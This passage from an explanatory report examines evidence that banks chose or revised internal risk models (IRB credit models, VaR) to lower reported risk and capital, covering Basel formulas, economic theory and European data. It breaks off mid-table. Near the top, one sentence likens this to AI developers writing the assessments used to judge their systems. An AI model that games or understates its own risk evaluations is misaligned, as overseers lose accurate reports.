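# Evidence that banks changed risk models to lower reported risk and capital

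## How a bank's own model sets the capital it must hold

Bank capital regulation requires a bank to fund part of its assets with its owners' money, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors and other creditors. The riskier the bank's assets, the more of this money it needs. For most banks, a regulator sets the riskiness of each type of asset in advance. The largest banks may use their own statistical models instead, once a supervisor has approved them. The economics blog Money and Banking estimated in *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) that about 100 banks worldwide do so.

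A bank whose own model sets its capital requirement can lower that requirement by taking less risk or by changing the model. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, economists and supervisors have gathered considerable evidence on the second method. This evidence is also useful outside banking, because developers of AI systems also write and revise the assessments that others use to judge how dangerous those systems are.

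### The capital ratio

Capital in this setting is a source of funding, which is easy to confuse with a reserve of cash. Take a bank with loans of 200, which it has funded with 190 of deposits and debt and 10 of shareholders' equity. If loans worth 10 go bad, the shareholders have lost everything and the depositors nothing. Regulators do not compare the 10 with the 200, though. They multiply each asset by a percentage for its riskiness, the risk weight, and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). Suppose the average weight is 50%. RWA are then 100, and the capital ratio is 10/100, or 10%. (Several definitions of capital exist. The strictest is common equity tier 1, and a ratio that uses it is a CET1 ratio.)

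Now suppose the bank replaces its model, and the new one calculates risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 90. The capital ratio rises to 10/90, or 11.1%, even though shareholders have put in no new money and borrowers are no more likely to repay. Under the old model, the bank would have needed 1.1 of new equity to reach the same ratio.

If the bank is content with a ratio of 10%, it can also pay 1 out to its shareholders and hold 9 of capital against the same loans. The ratio is then the same as before the model change, although the bank has a tenth less capital. The new model does lower the risk-weight density, which is RWA divided by total assets, from 50% to 45%. But density also falls when a bank sells risky loans and makes safe ones, so a fall in density alone does not show that the bank changed its model.

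### How models entered the rules

The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Member countries write its standards into their own law. The Committee's 1988 accord set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 8%, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. Under that accord, banks sorted their assets into a few broad categories, and every asset in a category carried the same charge. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compare this to a flat tax, which penalises a bank for holding safe assets and so distorts its lending. There was a serious case for letting banks use their own models, because a charge that follows the risk of each loan removes the distortion, and a bank usually knows its borrowers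 better than any regulator does.

In January 1996 the Committee allowed banks to use their own models to set capital for trading risk only, with effect from the end of 1997 at the latest. Basel II, published in June 2004, extended this to loans. Under the transitional schedule in the Basel II text on the BIS website, banks were to start using the simpler version of the loan models at the end of 2006 and the advanced version a year later; Germany introduced them in 2007. After the financial crisis began, the Committee tightened the rules on trading and securitisation in a 2009 package informally called "Basel 2.5". In December 2010 it issued Basel III, which required banks to hold more capital of better quality.

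The BIS says many people had lost faith in banks' reported ratios at the height of the crisis, and the Committee's studies found a worrying spread in how banks calculated RWA. The Committee completed Basel III only in 2017, when it added an output floor, which limits how far modelled RWA may fall below RWA calculated with the regulator's weights.

### From an estimate of default to a risk weight

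The standardised approach uses the regulator's weights, which are the same for every bank. The alternative for loans is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Under IRB, the bank estimates a few properties of each loan and puts them into the Committee's formula, which gives the risk weight.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines the inputs. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and the exposure at default (EAD) is the amount outstanding at the time of default. Under the foundation version of IRB, a bank estimates only the PD and takes the rest from the rules, while under the advanced version it estimates all of them.

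Multiplied together, the inputs give the expected loss. On a loan of €100 million with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45% that is €450,000 a year, which the bank should cover from interest income and provisions. Capital is for the years that are much worse than average, when many borrowers default at once. The Committee set the requirement so that losses should exceed a bank's capital about once in a thousand years, which is a confidence level of 99.9%. For a loan to a large company the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is

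K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

and RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD, where 12.5 is simply the inverse of the 8% minimum.

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R is a correlation that measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the general economy. The Committee's formula lowers it from 24% for the safest companies towards 12% for the riskiest. M is the loan's maturity in years, and the charge for long loans depends on the PD through b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

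In the formula, G(PD) converts the PD into a threshold for the value of the borrower's assets, below which the borrower defaults. The term with G(0.999) moves that threshold to where it would lie in the worst year in a thousand, assuming that a single factor, the state of the economy, links all borrowers. N converts the result back into a probability. For a company with an ordinary PD of 1%, this probability is about 14%, so about one in seven such borrowers would default in that year. Multiplying by an LGD of 45%, subtracting the expected loss and adjusting for a maturity of 2.5 years gives a K of about 7.4% of the loan.

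The results for standard cases appear in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of an annex to Basel II. These are the weights for a loan to a large company with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years:

| PD | Risk weight |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.65% |
| 0.10% | 29.65% |
| 0.50% | 69.61% |
| 1.00% | 92.32% |
| 5.00% | 149.86% |
| 10.00% | 193.09% |

If a bank halves its PD estimate from 1% to 0.5%, the risk weight falls by about a quarter, from 92.32% to 69.61%. On a €100 million loan, the 8% capital minimum drops from €7.4 million to €5.6 million. The weight falls by less than half for two reasons. The formula treats safer companies as more closely tied to the economy, so the terrible-year PD falls only from about 14% to about 10%. It also gives safer companies a larger maturity adjustment.

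The curve is steepest among good borrowers. Halving a PD of 0.10% reduces the risk weight by a third, while halving a PD of 10% reduces it by 22%. Cutting the PD from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by almost 23 points, while a cut ten times as large, from 10% to 5%, lowers it by only 43. Small revisions to the estimates for sound companies can therefore have a large effect on risk weights. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the rules that contains the 2017 reforms, still starts from the same inputs, though the rules on the BIS website now set a minimum PD of 0.05% for all borrowers except sovereigns.

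LGD affects K more directly, because K is proportional to it. For a mortgage with a PD of 1%, the Basel Committee's table gives a risk weight of 56.40% at an LGD of 45% and 31.33% at an LGD of 25%, so the risk weight falls in the same proportion as LGD. The LGD estimate should reflect losses in a downturn, when collateral sells for less. The Basel Committee considered prescribing a function to convert average LGDs into downturn LGDs, as it does for PDs, but decided against it because banks' methods were still developing. Banks on the advanced approach make that adjustment themselves, under supervisory standards.

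An estimate that is too low is hard to detect because defaults are rare and clustered. A bank with 200 large corporate borrowers should expect two defaults a year if the true PD is 1% and one if it is 0.5%. A single year of data cannot distinguish the two, and a run of good years would make either PD look lower than it is. The capital figure is based on a one-in-a-thousand loss, and no one will ever have enough years of data to test that. A change of model is not suspicious in itself, because banks have to update their models routinely. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, all of which need constant validation and recalibration.

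### Value-at-risk and its daily test

Bonds, shares and derivatives that a bank holds for trading can lose value on any day because market prices move, even if no one defaults. Banks usually measure this risk with value-at-risk (VaR), a model's estimate of the loss that the bank will not exceed, with a stated probability, over a stated period. If the one-day VaR at 99% is €10 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more.

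For capital, the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) required a 99% VaR over ten trading days, because losses can build up for longer than a day. A bank could scale up its one-day figure to get there, typically by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The charge was the previous day's VaR or three times the average of the last sixty days, whichever was higher, and the bank multiplied the charge by 12.5 to bring it into RWA. A steady one-day VaR of €10 million thus becomes €31.6 million over ten days, a charge of €95 million and RWA of nearly €1.2 billion. Every million that a new model takes off the daily figure takes about €119 million off RWA. (The Committee revised this framework in 2016.)

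The multiplier of three was a cushion for weaknesses that the Basel Committee knew about, such as extreme price moves occurring more often than a normal distribution implies. The bank still chose how much price history to use, with a minimum of one year, and how far gains in one market would offset losses in another. The Committee warned that a short history could produce a very low VaR if it covered a calm period.

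Trading models are easier to check than credit models because their predictions can be compared with actual results every day. This comparison is called backtesting, and a day on which the loss exceeds the reported VaR is called an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) prescribes one-day rather than ten-day VaR for backtesting, because traders change their positions so much over ten days that the result no longer reflects the portfolio the model measured. Even within a day, fee income can raise the trading result and hide a weak model, so the Committee urged banks to run a second test on the hypothetical profit or loss from unchanged positions.

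An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. Four or fewer raise no concern. If there are five to nine, the supervisor asks questions, and if there are ten or more, the supervisor presumes the model is faulty. The multiplier can also rise if there are five or more.

The test often fails to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. The Basel Committee calculated that an accurate model will have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years by chance. A model whose VaR actually covers only 98% of days will have four or fewer in 43.9% of years. If trading results follow a normal distribution, that second model's VaR is about 12% too low. A bank could therefore understate its VaR by that much and still pass the test in nearly half of all years.

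### Four reasons why modelled risk falls

The Committee asked banks to explain each exception and listed possible causes. Some were errors, such as an overseas office misreporting its positions or a wrong divisor in the code. Others were an imprecise model, unforeseen market moves, and heavy losses on trades made during the day. The list did not include choosing a model because it gave a low estimate of risk.

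That possibility is one of several to consider whenever a bank reports less risk than before. Suppose the average risk weight on a bank's corporate loans fell from 92% last year to 70% now. The loans may have become safer because the bank dropped its weak borrowers or took better collateral. In that case, later losses should fall too, and the interest the bank charges probably should as well. Or the loans may be the same and the measurement more accurate, because the old model overstated the risk, perhaps because it was based on little data. Then defaults should match the new default probabilities better than they matched the old ones, and a bank that improves its models everywhere should find that estimated risk rises in some portfolios.

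The fall may also be a mistake. Honest mistakes should occur in both directions and should not cluster in banks that are short of capital, but this is an imperfect test. A bank will look for an error that raises its requirement, because the error costs it money, but an error that lowers the requirement can go unnoticed for years. Even careless banks may therefore end up with errors that mostly lower their requirements.

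Finally, the bank may have changed its model or method because the new one lowers reported risk, not because it measures risk better. This report calls that a strategic model change. Such changes should lead to understated risk, especially where the bank gains most from understating it.

A bank can make such a change without breaking any rule. For example, a bank's analysts might build three models of the same corporate portfolio that fit the limited record of past defaults about equally well but give average PDs of 0.5%, 0.75% and 1%. The bank submits the first. Every number in the application is true, the method is respectable, and a supervisor who sees only that model has good grounds to approve it. But the model gives a typical loan a risk weight of 69.61%, compared with 82.78% under the middle model, and the bank took that difference into account when it chose. Supervisory approval lets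 the bank use the model but doesn't show why the bank preferred it. Behn and colleagues studied German banks that all used approved models. They write that the banks "optimized" their capital requirements within the discretion they had, though they allow that other readings of their data are possible.

A single model change can also have several causes. A bank may set out to repair a poor model, find a dozen improvements, and rush through the ones that lower RWA. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell from one change why the bank made it, so researchers have had to look for patterns across many loans, banks or years.

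## When theory says a bank gains by understating risk

Economists have used simple mathematical models of a bank and its regulator to study when a bank has a motive to understate its risk and what traces that would leave. They disagree about remedies, but in all their models a bank understates its risk when it gains more from holding less capital than it expects to lose in penalties.

### What the bank knows and the regulator doesn't

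In most of these models, the bank knows how risky its assets are, but the regulator doesn't and sets the capital requirement from the bank's report. The regulator later sees an outcome, such as the year's defaults, but this is a noisy signal of how risky the assets were.

The bank must also prefer less capital to more. If equity cost a bank no more than debt, it would gain nothing from a lower requirement. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, traces the preference to tax rules that favour debt, and to deposit insurance and the expectation of bailouts, which make borrowing cheaper for banks. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, gives the bank a fixed amount of equity, so that a lower requirement lets it lend more. With equity of 10, the bank can lend 100 if the requirement is 10% of loans, and 125 if it is 8%. Insured depositors don't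 charge the bank more for the extra risk, and shareholders can lose no more than they put in.

### Audits and leverage limits

Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, studies one remedy, in which the regulator can audit a bank and penalise a false report. He concludes that the regulator should audit the safest banks most. No bank gains by claiming to be riskier than it is, so the regulator can believe a report of high risk without checking it. But a report of low risk may come from a safe bank or from a risky one that wants a lower capital requirement.

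If a false report saves a bank €2 million and the penalty is €10 million, auditing one such report in five removes the expected gain. If the false report saves €5 million, the regulator has to audit one in two. This works only if an audit uncovers the true risk, which is hard when the bank has submitted a credible model and withheld two less favourable ones.

In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) argues that weaker supervisors, who often can't identify or punish a dishonest bank, may also need a leverage limit. This is a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that takes no account of risk. It makes shareholders put more of their own money at stake, so they gain less from keeping the profits of good years and leaving the worst losses to others. Blum points out that the limit also raises the bank's net worth, so supervisors can take more from a dishonest bank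 they catch.

Colliard disagrees with Blum about the remedy. Blum's setup has two types of bank and two levels of loss. Colliard finds that with more types, the regulator should make the requirement respond less to the bank's report, and that this amounts to a leverage limit only when there are exactly two types. He also warns that a leverage limit gives riskier banks more reason to adopt an optimistic model. The limit binds on the safest banks, which then lend less, and interest rates rise. This makes lending more profitable for riskier banks that the limit does not constrain. Colliard applies the same warning to floors based on the standardised approach, which include the output floor.

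### Penalties that arrive after the bank has failed

In Colliard's own model, a bank chooses which risk model to report. Each risk model is a full distribution of possible loan losses, and the bank knows which one is correct. Reporting a more optimistic one has drawbacks, because the bank has to persuade the supervisor and may mislead its own managers, but Colliard assumes that these drawbacks alone are not enough to stop the bank from doing so.

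Penalties can lead each bank to report the model that fits it, if the models make clearly different forecasts. Suppose a safe bank has a 95% chance of a low-loss year, as the optimistic model forecasts, and a risky bank has an 80% chance, as the conservative model forecasts. Either bank could earn 10 by using the standardised approach instead. The regulator sets penalties so that a bank reporting the optimistic model keeps 10.53 after a low-loss year and nothing after a high-loss year. A safe bank that reports the optimistic model expects 95% of 10.53, which is 10. A risky bank that reports it expects only 80% of 10.53, about 8.4, so it does better to report the conservative model and keep 10 whatever its losses. The scheme can fail if the forecasts are too close together, or if the safe bank could earn much more than the risky one under the standardised approach.

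Risk models tend to give similar predictions for ordinary years, for which there is plenty of data, but different predictions for disasters. Suppose two models of a bank with loans of 100 both predict losses of 1 to 3 in most years but differ on how often losses reach 8. The more optimistic model gives the bank a capital requirement of 4. The regulator can't tell from ordinary years which model is right, and by the time a loss of 8 arrives, the bank has failed and can't pay a penalty.

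Colliard finds only costly ways around this problem. The regulator can require so much capital that even the bank that looks safest would survive and be able to pay a penalty. It can promise to bail out failed banks only if they had reported high risk. Or it can let banks that report high risk keep extra profit, to reward honesty. The first option gives some support to Blum's point about net worth, regardless of the case for leverage limits.

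In the journal version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), Colliard gives more weight to auditing. The supervisor makes capital ratios less sensitive to risk to save on audits. Colliard also drops the assumption that all supervisors want the same thing. If a national supervisor prefers capital ratios that differ from the international rules, its best policy is to tolerate biased models, so a low risk estimate may suit both the bank and the authority that approves it.

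### Why a regulator might not demand every model

Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, drop the assumption that the bank knows its risk. The bank has to build models to find out, and it can build several and show the regulator only some of them. They show by example that it can do harm for the regulator to look at all the models, even at no cost.

Their bank owes 1 and has 1 in cash, plus other assets whose value is uncertain. It can spend the cash on a project that returns 2 or nothing. There are four equally likely states of the world:

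| State | Chance of success | Project's net value | Shareholders' gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state 4. Shareholders want it to invest in state 2 as well, where the bank's other assets are worth 0.3 and creditors would bear most of the loss. In state 3 those assets are worth 0.8, and shareholders would rather not risk them.

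The bank can build a detailed model, which identifies the state, or a coarse one, which can only tell state 1 from the rest. If the regulator sees everything, it permits the project only in state 4 under the detailed model, and shareholders gain 0.15 on average. Under the coarse model, it permits the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project is worth doing on average across them, and shareholders gain 0.185 on average. The bank therefore builds only the coarse model. It then invests even in state 3, where the project is bad for its own shareholders too.

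If the regulator doesn't check beyond the coarse model, the bank builds both a coarse and a detailed model and privately uses the detailed one to avoid state 3. This doubles the project's combined expected value to all parties, from 0.05 to 0.10.

The example supports limited monitoring only in narrow circumstances. If the bank owes 0.8 instead of 1, it builds the detailed model even under full monitoring, so the regulator should look at everything. The result also assumes that the regulator can't dictate which models the bank builds. Still, the example suggests why a bank might keep one model for its supervisor and another for its own decisions. Researchers may then be able to infer what the bank believes about risk from the interest rates it charges, even if its reported estimates leave this out.

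### The condition for an honest report

How steep do penalties have to be? Sizova derives an answer for a bank whose investment of 1 fails with probability ω. The bank reports a probability ω′, which determines both its required capital K(ω′) and the penalty T(ω′) that it pays if the investment fails. A risk-neutral bank, which cares only about its average result, has the payoff

U = 1 − K(ω′) − ωT(ω′).

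The penalty is multiplied by the true ω because the bank's report has no effect on how often it fails. The bank chooses the report that maximises U, so it sets the derivative with respect to ω′ to zero:

−K′(ω′) − ωT′(ω′) = 0.

The regulator wants the solution to be the true probability, whatever that is. Putting ω′ = ω gives

K′(ω) = −ωT′(ω).

If the bank slightly lowers its reported risk, it is certain to save a little capital, but it faces a higher penalty, which it incurs with probability ω. The condition requires the expected increase in the penalty to equal the capital saved. Because required capital rises with reported risk, the penalty must fall as reported risk rises, so the banks that report the least risk must face the largest penalties if they fail.

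The condition deters large understatements as well as small ones. If T satisfies it, the slope of the payoff at a report ω′ is K′(ω′) × (ω/ω′ − 1). This slope is positive whenever ω′ is below the true value ω, so raising the report towards ω increases the payoff.

Sizova's numerical example sets required capital at 1 − 0.19/(2ω), so a bank with a 40% chance of failure must hold 0.76 and one with a 25% chance must hold 0.62. Both failure rates are far above those of real banks. To satisfy the condition, the penalty must be 0.46 higher for a bank that reports 25% than for one that reports 40%. A bank whose true risk is 40% saves 0.14 of capital by reporting 25%, but it expects to pay 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.19, in extra penalties. A bank whose true risk is 25% expects to pay only 0.12 extra, which is less than the 0.14 it saves, so it gains by reporting 25%.

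In the 2021 version of the paper, Sizova's requirement for a risk-neutral bank is that the penalty change 1/ω times as fast as capital, where ω is the probability of failure. That is four times as fast if the probability is 25%, and a hundred times as fast if it is 1%, because the bank will then escape the penalty in 99 cases out of 100. Penalties of that size soon exceed what a failed bank can pay, which is the same difficulty Colliard describes.

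Real penalties could be smaller than in this setup, where the payoff treats a unit of capital as costing the bank as much as a unit of penalty. Capital still belongs to the shareholders and costs them only the extra expense of equity finance. Penalties could also be smaller for risk-averse banks, which dislike an uncertain penalty more than a certain one equal to its average.

### The 1996 penalty in numbers

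The 1996 rules for trading risk impose a penalty of this kind by raising the multiplier on value-at-risk (VaR) as the number of exceptions in the year increases. The first two columns below come from Sizova's summary of the rules. The third, calculated from them, shows how far a bank would have to understate its VaR for the saving to equal the penalty.

| Exceptions in a year | Multiplier | Break-even understatement |
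|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | 3.40 | 11.8% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 14.3% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 17.8% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 20.0% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 22.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 25.0% |

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is 100. If it reports 100 and has few exceptions, it needs capital of 3 × 100 = 300. If it reports 50, it needs 150. Even if it then has many exceptions and the supervisor applies the maximum multiplier of 4, it needs only 200, a third less than if it had reported honestly. Understating VaR by more than 25%, which here means reporting less than 75, therefore lowers the capital requirement even at the maximum multiplier, unless the supervisor withdraws the model.

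The maximum penalty also falls when a bank reports a lower VaR, although the truth-telling condition requires it to rise. The supervisor adds at most 1 to the multiplier, which applies to the reported VaR. With ten or more exceptions, a bank that reported a VaR of 75 must therefore hold an extra 75 in capital, while a bank that reported 50 must hold an extra 50.

Smaller understatements come close to breaking even. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a VaR that is 12% too low should produce about five exceptions in 250 days, which raises the multiplier to 3.40 and brings the charge back to 299 (3.40 × 88). A VaR that is 25% too low should produce about ten, which raises the multiplier to 4 and brings the charge to 300 (4 × 75). The higher multiplier roughly restores the missing capital but adds no further penalty. The capital is restored late, because exceptions have to accumulate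 first, and it may not be restored at all, because a model that is 12% too low still passes the test in nearly half of all years. If the multiplier were the only sanction, a risk-neutral bank would do slightly better by understating.

So the deterrent must come mainly from the supervisor's power to stop the bank from using its model. The supervisor may do this at five exceptions, and the rules call for it at ten. Again assuming a normal distribution, a bank that reported half its true VaR should expect about 30 exceptions in a year and could hardly expect to keep its model if the supervisor followed the rules, but a bank that understated its VaR by 12% could reasonably hope to keep using its model. Sizova, who also collected data on banks' model revisions, likewise considers supervisory action crucial because the extra capital charges are so small.

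Cuoco and Liu took a more favourable view of the multiplier in *An Analysis of VaR-Based Capital Requirements* (2006). They calculated numerically how a risk-averse bank would best respond to the backtesting rules over time, weighing today's saving against the capital it will need later. According to Colliard's summary, they found that the threat of higher future requirements strongly disciplines the bank. The simple arithmetic above leaves out the value of keeping future requirements low. The discipline should be weakest for a bank that cares mostly about the next few quarters or may not survive them.

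Basel III halved the additions to the multiplier, which now run from 0.20 to 0.50. Sizova argues that this makes understatement more tempting. Her formula keeps the base multiplier at 3, which would make the maximum 3.5 and lower the break-even understatement from 25% to about 14%. But the Basel Committee's revised standard halved the base as well, to 1.5. The maximum is therefore 2, still a third above the base, and the break-even point stays at 25%. An honest report of 100 now leads to a charge of 150, and a report of 50 to a charge of 75, or 100 with the full penalty. The penalty per unit of reported risk is half what it was, but so is the capital that a bank saves by understating. (Amounts in euros need not halve, because Basel III applies the multiplier to a measure that looks further into the tail of losses.)

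### What the data should show

If banks choose models strategically, they should understate risk more when capital is scarce. In Colliard's model, more banks select optimistic risk models when demand for loans rises, when minimum capital requirements rise, or when those requirements become more sensitive to reported risk. Honest modelling errors should not respond to any of these changes, so this prediction is the most useful one for distinguishing strategic choices from honest errors. But a bank short of capital may also reduce its actual risk, so researchers need to compare different estimates for the same loans or check the estimates against later losses.

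Understatement should also be more common where supervisors audit rarely, lack the expertise to challenge a model, or have national reasons to accept it. This prediction is less helpful for distinguishing deliberate understatement from carelessness, because careless errors also last longest under weak supervision. Leitner and Yilmaz argue that closer monitoring may lead a bank to build cruder models, so fewer optimistic models need not mean better information.

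Finally, theory predicts that banks will understate risk more when the penalty is further off. Understatement is therefore more likely in loan models than in trading models, which are tested every day. A bank whose trading model had no exceptions in the past year can have four without its multiplier rising, so it has more room to understate than a bank that already has four. A bank close to failure also has little reason to fear a penalty, because it may fail before the penalty takes effect.

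## Risk weights before and after banks adopted their own credit models

From 2007, European banks could adopt the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for their loans. In *Back to the roots of internal credit risk models*, Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2024) followed 52 listed banks that did so in 14 European countries. Mean risk-weight density at these banks fell from 49.8% in 2007 to 35.5% in 2019. Density hardly changed at banks that stayed on the standardised approach. A fall as large as the one at the IRB banks would have raised a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to 14% with no change in its capital or total assets.

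Density can fall even when banks have not understated their risk, so economists have tried to separate the possible causes. They first compared whole banks before and after approval and then, with better data, compared individual loans.

### What happened when supervisors approved the models

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, focus on the date each bank received approval to use its own credit models. Their sample covers 115 banks in 21 OECD countries, all approved between 2007 and 2010, with annual accounts for 2004 to 2010. Because approvals came in different years, they could compare each bank with its own past while controlling for anything that affected all banks in the same year. They also controlled for each bank's size and lending and for growth in its home economy.

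Density was 2.9 percentage points lower after approval. For the average bank, this was a fall from 51.5% to 48.6%, which raises the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche consider this a sizeable change because much of the debate over Basel III concerned an increase in requirements of about two percentage points.

Regulators meant the new approach to require slightly less capital, as compensation for the cost of building the models, so the average fall is not evidence of gaming on its own. Behn and colleagues applied the IRB formula to corporate loans that German banks still held under the standardised approach, and the formula alone reduced the average risk weight from 61.6% to 59.0%, a fall of about 4%. Mariathasan and Merrouche measured a fall of between 5% and 6% of the starting level. The samples are too different to subtract one figure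 from the other, but the regulators' calibration may account for much of the average effect.

Mariathasan and Merrouche consider the four usual explanations for the fall in risk weights: safer assets, better measurement, honest error and strategic choice of models. Knowing where the fall was largest helps to distinguish between them.

To test the first explanation, they replaced total lending with separate figures for corporate loans, home loans and liquid assets. Few banks publish these figures, so the sample shrank from as many as 597 annual observations to 148, and the effect of approval on the average bank was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they dropped the controls for each year. This is weak evidence, because without those controls the estimated effect of approval includes anything that reduced density everywhere after 2007, such as a general retreat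 from risk during the crisis.

The effect did persist among weakly capitalised banks, even with the separate loan categories. These banks had a low ratio of Tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1, to total assets. In the main version, a ratio counts as low if it is below the sample average plus one standard deviation, which probably covers most of the banks. But in the larger sample, the result also holds when the cutoff is the average itself. This fits the theory that banks choose models strategically. But a bank short of capital may also move into safer assets, and three broad categories capture only some of that movement.

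The second explanation implies that banks could reduce their capital without becoming more fragile. After approval, weakly capitalised banks did reduce capital relative to total assets. Mariathasan and Merrouche then looked at banks that went bankrupt in 2007–10 or that governments recapitalised, nationalised or forced into a merger. Density rose before the failure at banks that had not adopted IRB, as it should when a bank's assets get worse. It did not rise at failing banks that had adopted IRB, and it fell at those that were also weakly capitalised. This is their most convincing test because it checks reported risk against what later happened to the bank, but a sample of 115 banks can't contain very many failures.

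If the models were too optimistic because of honest errors, banks that relied on them should also have made more bad loans. But impaired loans did not increase after approval at weakly capitalised banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledge that these banks may have been slower to admit that loans had gone bad. They also find that density fell less in countries with strong rules on external audits and more in countries whose supervisors had many IRB banks to oversee. They argue that honest errors would not depend on supervision, because a supervisor rarely knows more about a bank's risks than the bank does. But a supervisor who has seen other banks' models may well notice a mistake that the bank has missed, which weakens this argument.

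Banks adopt IRB where it suits their assets, which also makes its effect harder to measure. A bank with many safe mortgages gains more from its own models than a bank with many risky business loans, so the effect on adopters may be larger than the effect approval would have at other banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche corrected for this by first estimating how likely each bank was to adopt IRB, and the effect became only slightly smaller.

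The researchers conclude that strategic modelling is the only explanation that fits all their results, but they can't rule out that the other explanations contributed. All their evidence for strategic modelling is indirect, because they could not see the banks' estimates or the loans.

### Why density kept falling

In the European sample, density also kept falling for years after approval. The figures below, from Böhnke and colleagues, are national averages for banks that adopted IRB. The number of banks drops from 52 at approval to 41 ten years later because some banks adopted IRB too late to have a ten-year record.

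| Country | At approval | 5 years later | 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 55.7% | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| Belgium | 28.7% | 26.9% | 25.0% |
| Denmark | 47.6% | 39.4% | 35.1% |
| Finland | 33.5% | 30.5% | 36.7% |
| Germany | 44.4% | 42.9% | 35.1% |
| Ireland | 63.5% | 50.2% | 48.8% |
| Italy | 56.1% | 50.1% | 34.2% |
| Spain | 60.5% | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| Sweden | 41.5% | 25.2% | 17.7% |
| Switzerland | 17.5% | 22.7% | 30.5% |
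| All 14 countries | 46.1% | 40.3% | 36.9% |

The standard deviation of density across banks fell from 18.7 points in 2007 to 13.2 in 2019. Böhnke and colleagues found this convergence more striking than the fall in density itself, because models that respond to risk should reveal differences that the standardised approach hides, and so widen the gap between banks in riskier and safer countries. Ten years after approval, the average Italian bank in the sample reported a slightly lower density than the average German one, even though most banks hold mainly domestic assets and investors charged far more over the period to insure Italian government debt than German.

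Böhnke and colleagues found that bank size, loan losses, country risk and the date of adoption did not fully explain this. They then grouped countries by sovereign risk and by scores from a World Bank survey of regulation and supervision. Banks in Sweden and Denmark, which scored lowest for the strictness of their capital rules, reduced density sharply when their models were approved and continued to reduce it. Banks in Switzerland and Austria, where supervisors have the most power, reduced it less. Density at banks in Ireland, Italy and Spain changed little at first, which suggests that the models initially reflected their higher risk, but it then fell faster than in most other countries. Böhnke and colleagues suspect that authorities enforce capital rules strictly only when this doesn't threaten their banks' survival.

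The grouping is rather fragile. Belgium's score for supervisory power (10.9 out of 14) is close to Austria's (11.2), but density in Belgium fell steadily. Finland's capital rules score 4.9 out of 10, not far above Denmark's 4.5, and Finnish density ended higher than it began. With 52 banks in 14 countries, one large bank can move a national average. Böhnke and colleagues report, though, that the results hold under other groupings.

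Some of the fall also has harmless causes. Irish and Spanish banks had bad property loans to get rid of after the crisis, and Nordic banks hold many mortgages, which models often rate as low-risk. Banks also introduced their models one portfolio at a time, so each new portfolio could lower density years after the first approval. The study shows that the usual measures of risk don't fully explain the convergence. The unexplained part could be strategic or could reflect risk that those measures miss.

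We cannot settle this from density because it depends on both what a bank owns and how the bank measures the risk. Data on individual loans separate the two. If a bank reports a probability of default (PD) of 1% for a thousand loans and 30 of them default within the year, the estimate was too low for that year, whatever else is on the balance sheet. A high interest rate on a loan with a low PD suggests that the bank did not fully trust the PD.

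### Two estimates for the same borrower

Behn and colleagues obtained such data from the German credit register, in which the Bundesbank records loans of at least €1.5 million. From 2008, banks also had to report each borrower's PD, the loan's risk weight and any loss. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied to use IRB, but they made about half of the loans.

These 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once. Each bank gave the supervisor a plan for transferring its portfolios within five years. Before it could transfer a portfolio, it had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years, and then wait for the supervisor to examine the model. Supervisors were short of staff and generally took applications in the order they arrived. So for several years, the same bank had some corporate loans under IRB and others under the standardised approach. It reported PDs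 for both because it needed them to get its models approved, but only the PDs for IRB loans affected its capital requirement.

This makes the standardised loans a useful control group. If the recession or poor modelling skill had caused the errors, the errors should appear in both groups. The table compares the average reported PD with the share of loans that defaulted over the following year.

| Year | Standardised loans: reported PD | Standardised loans: defaults | IRB loans: reported PD | IRB loans: defaults |
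|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

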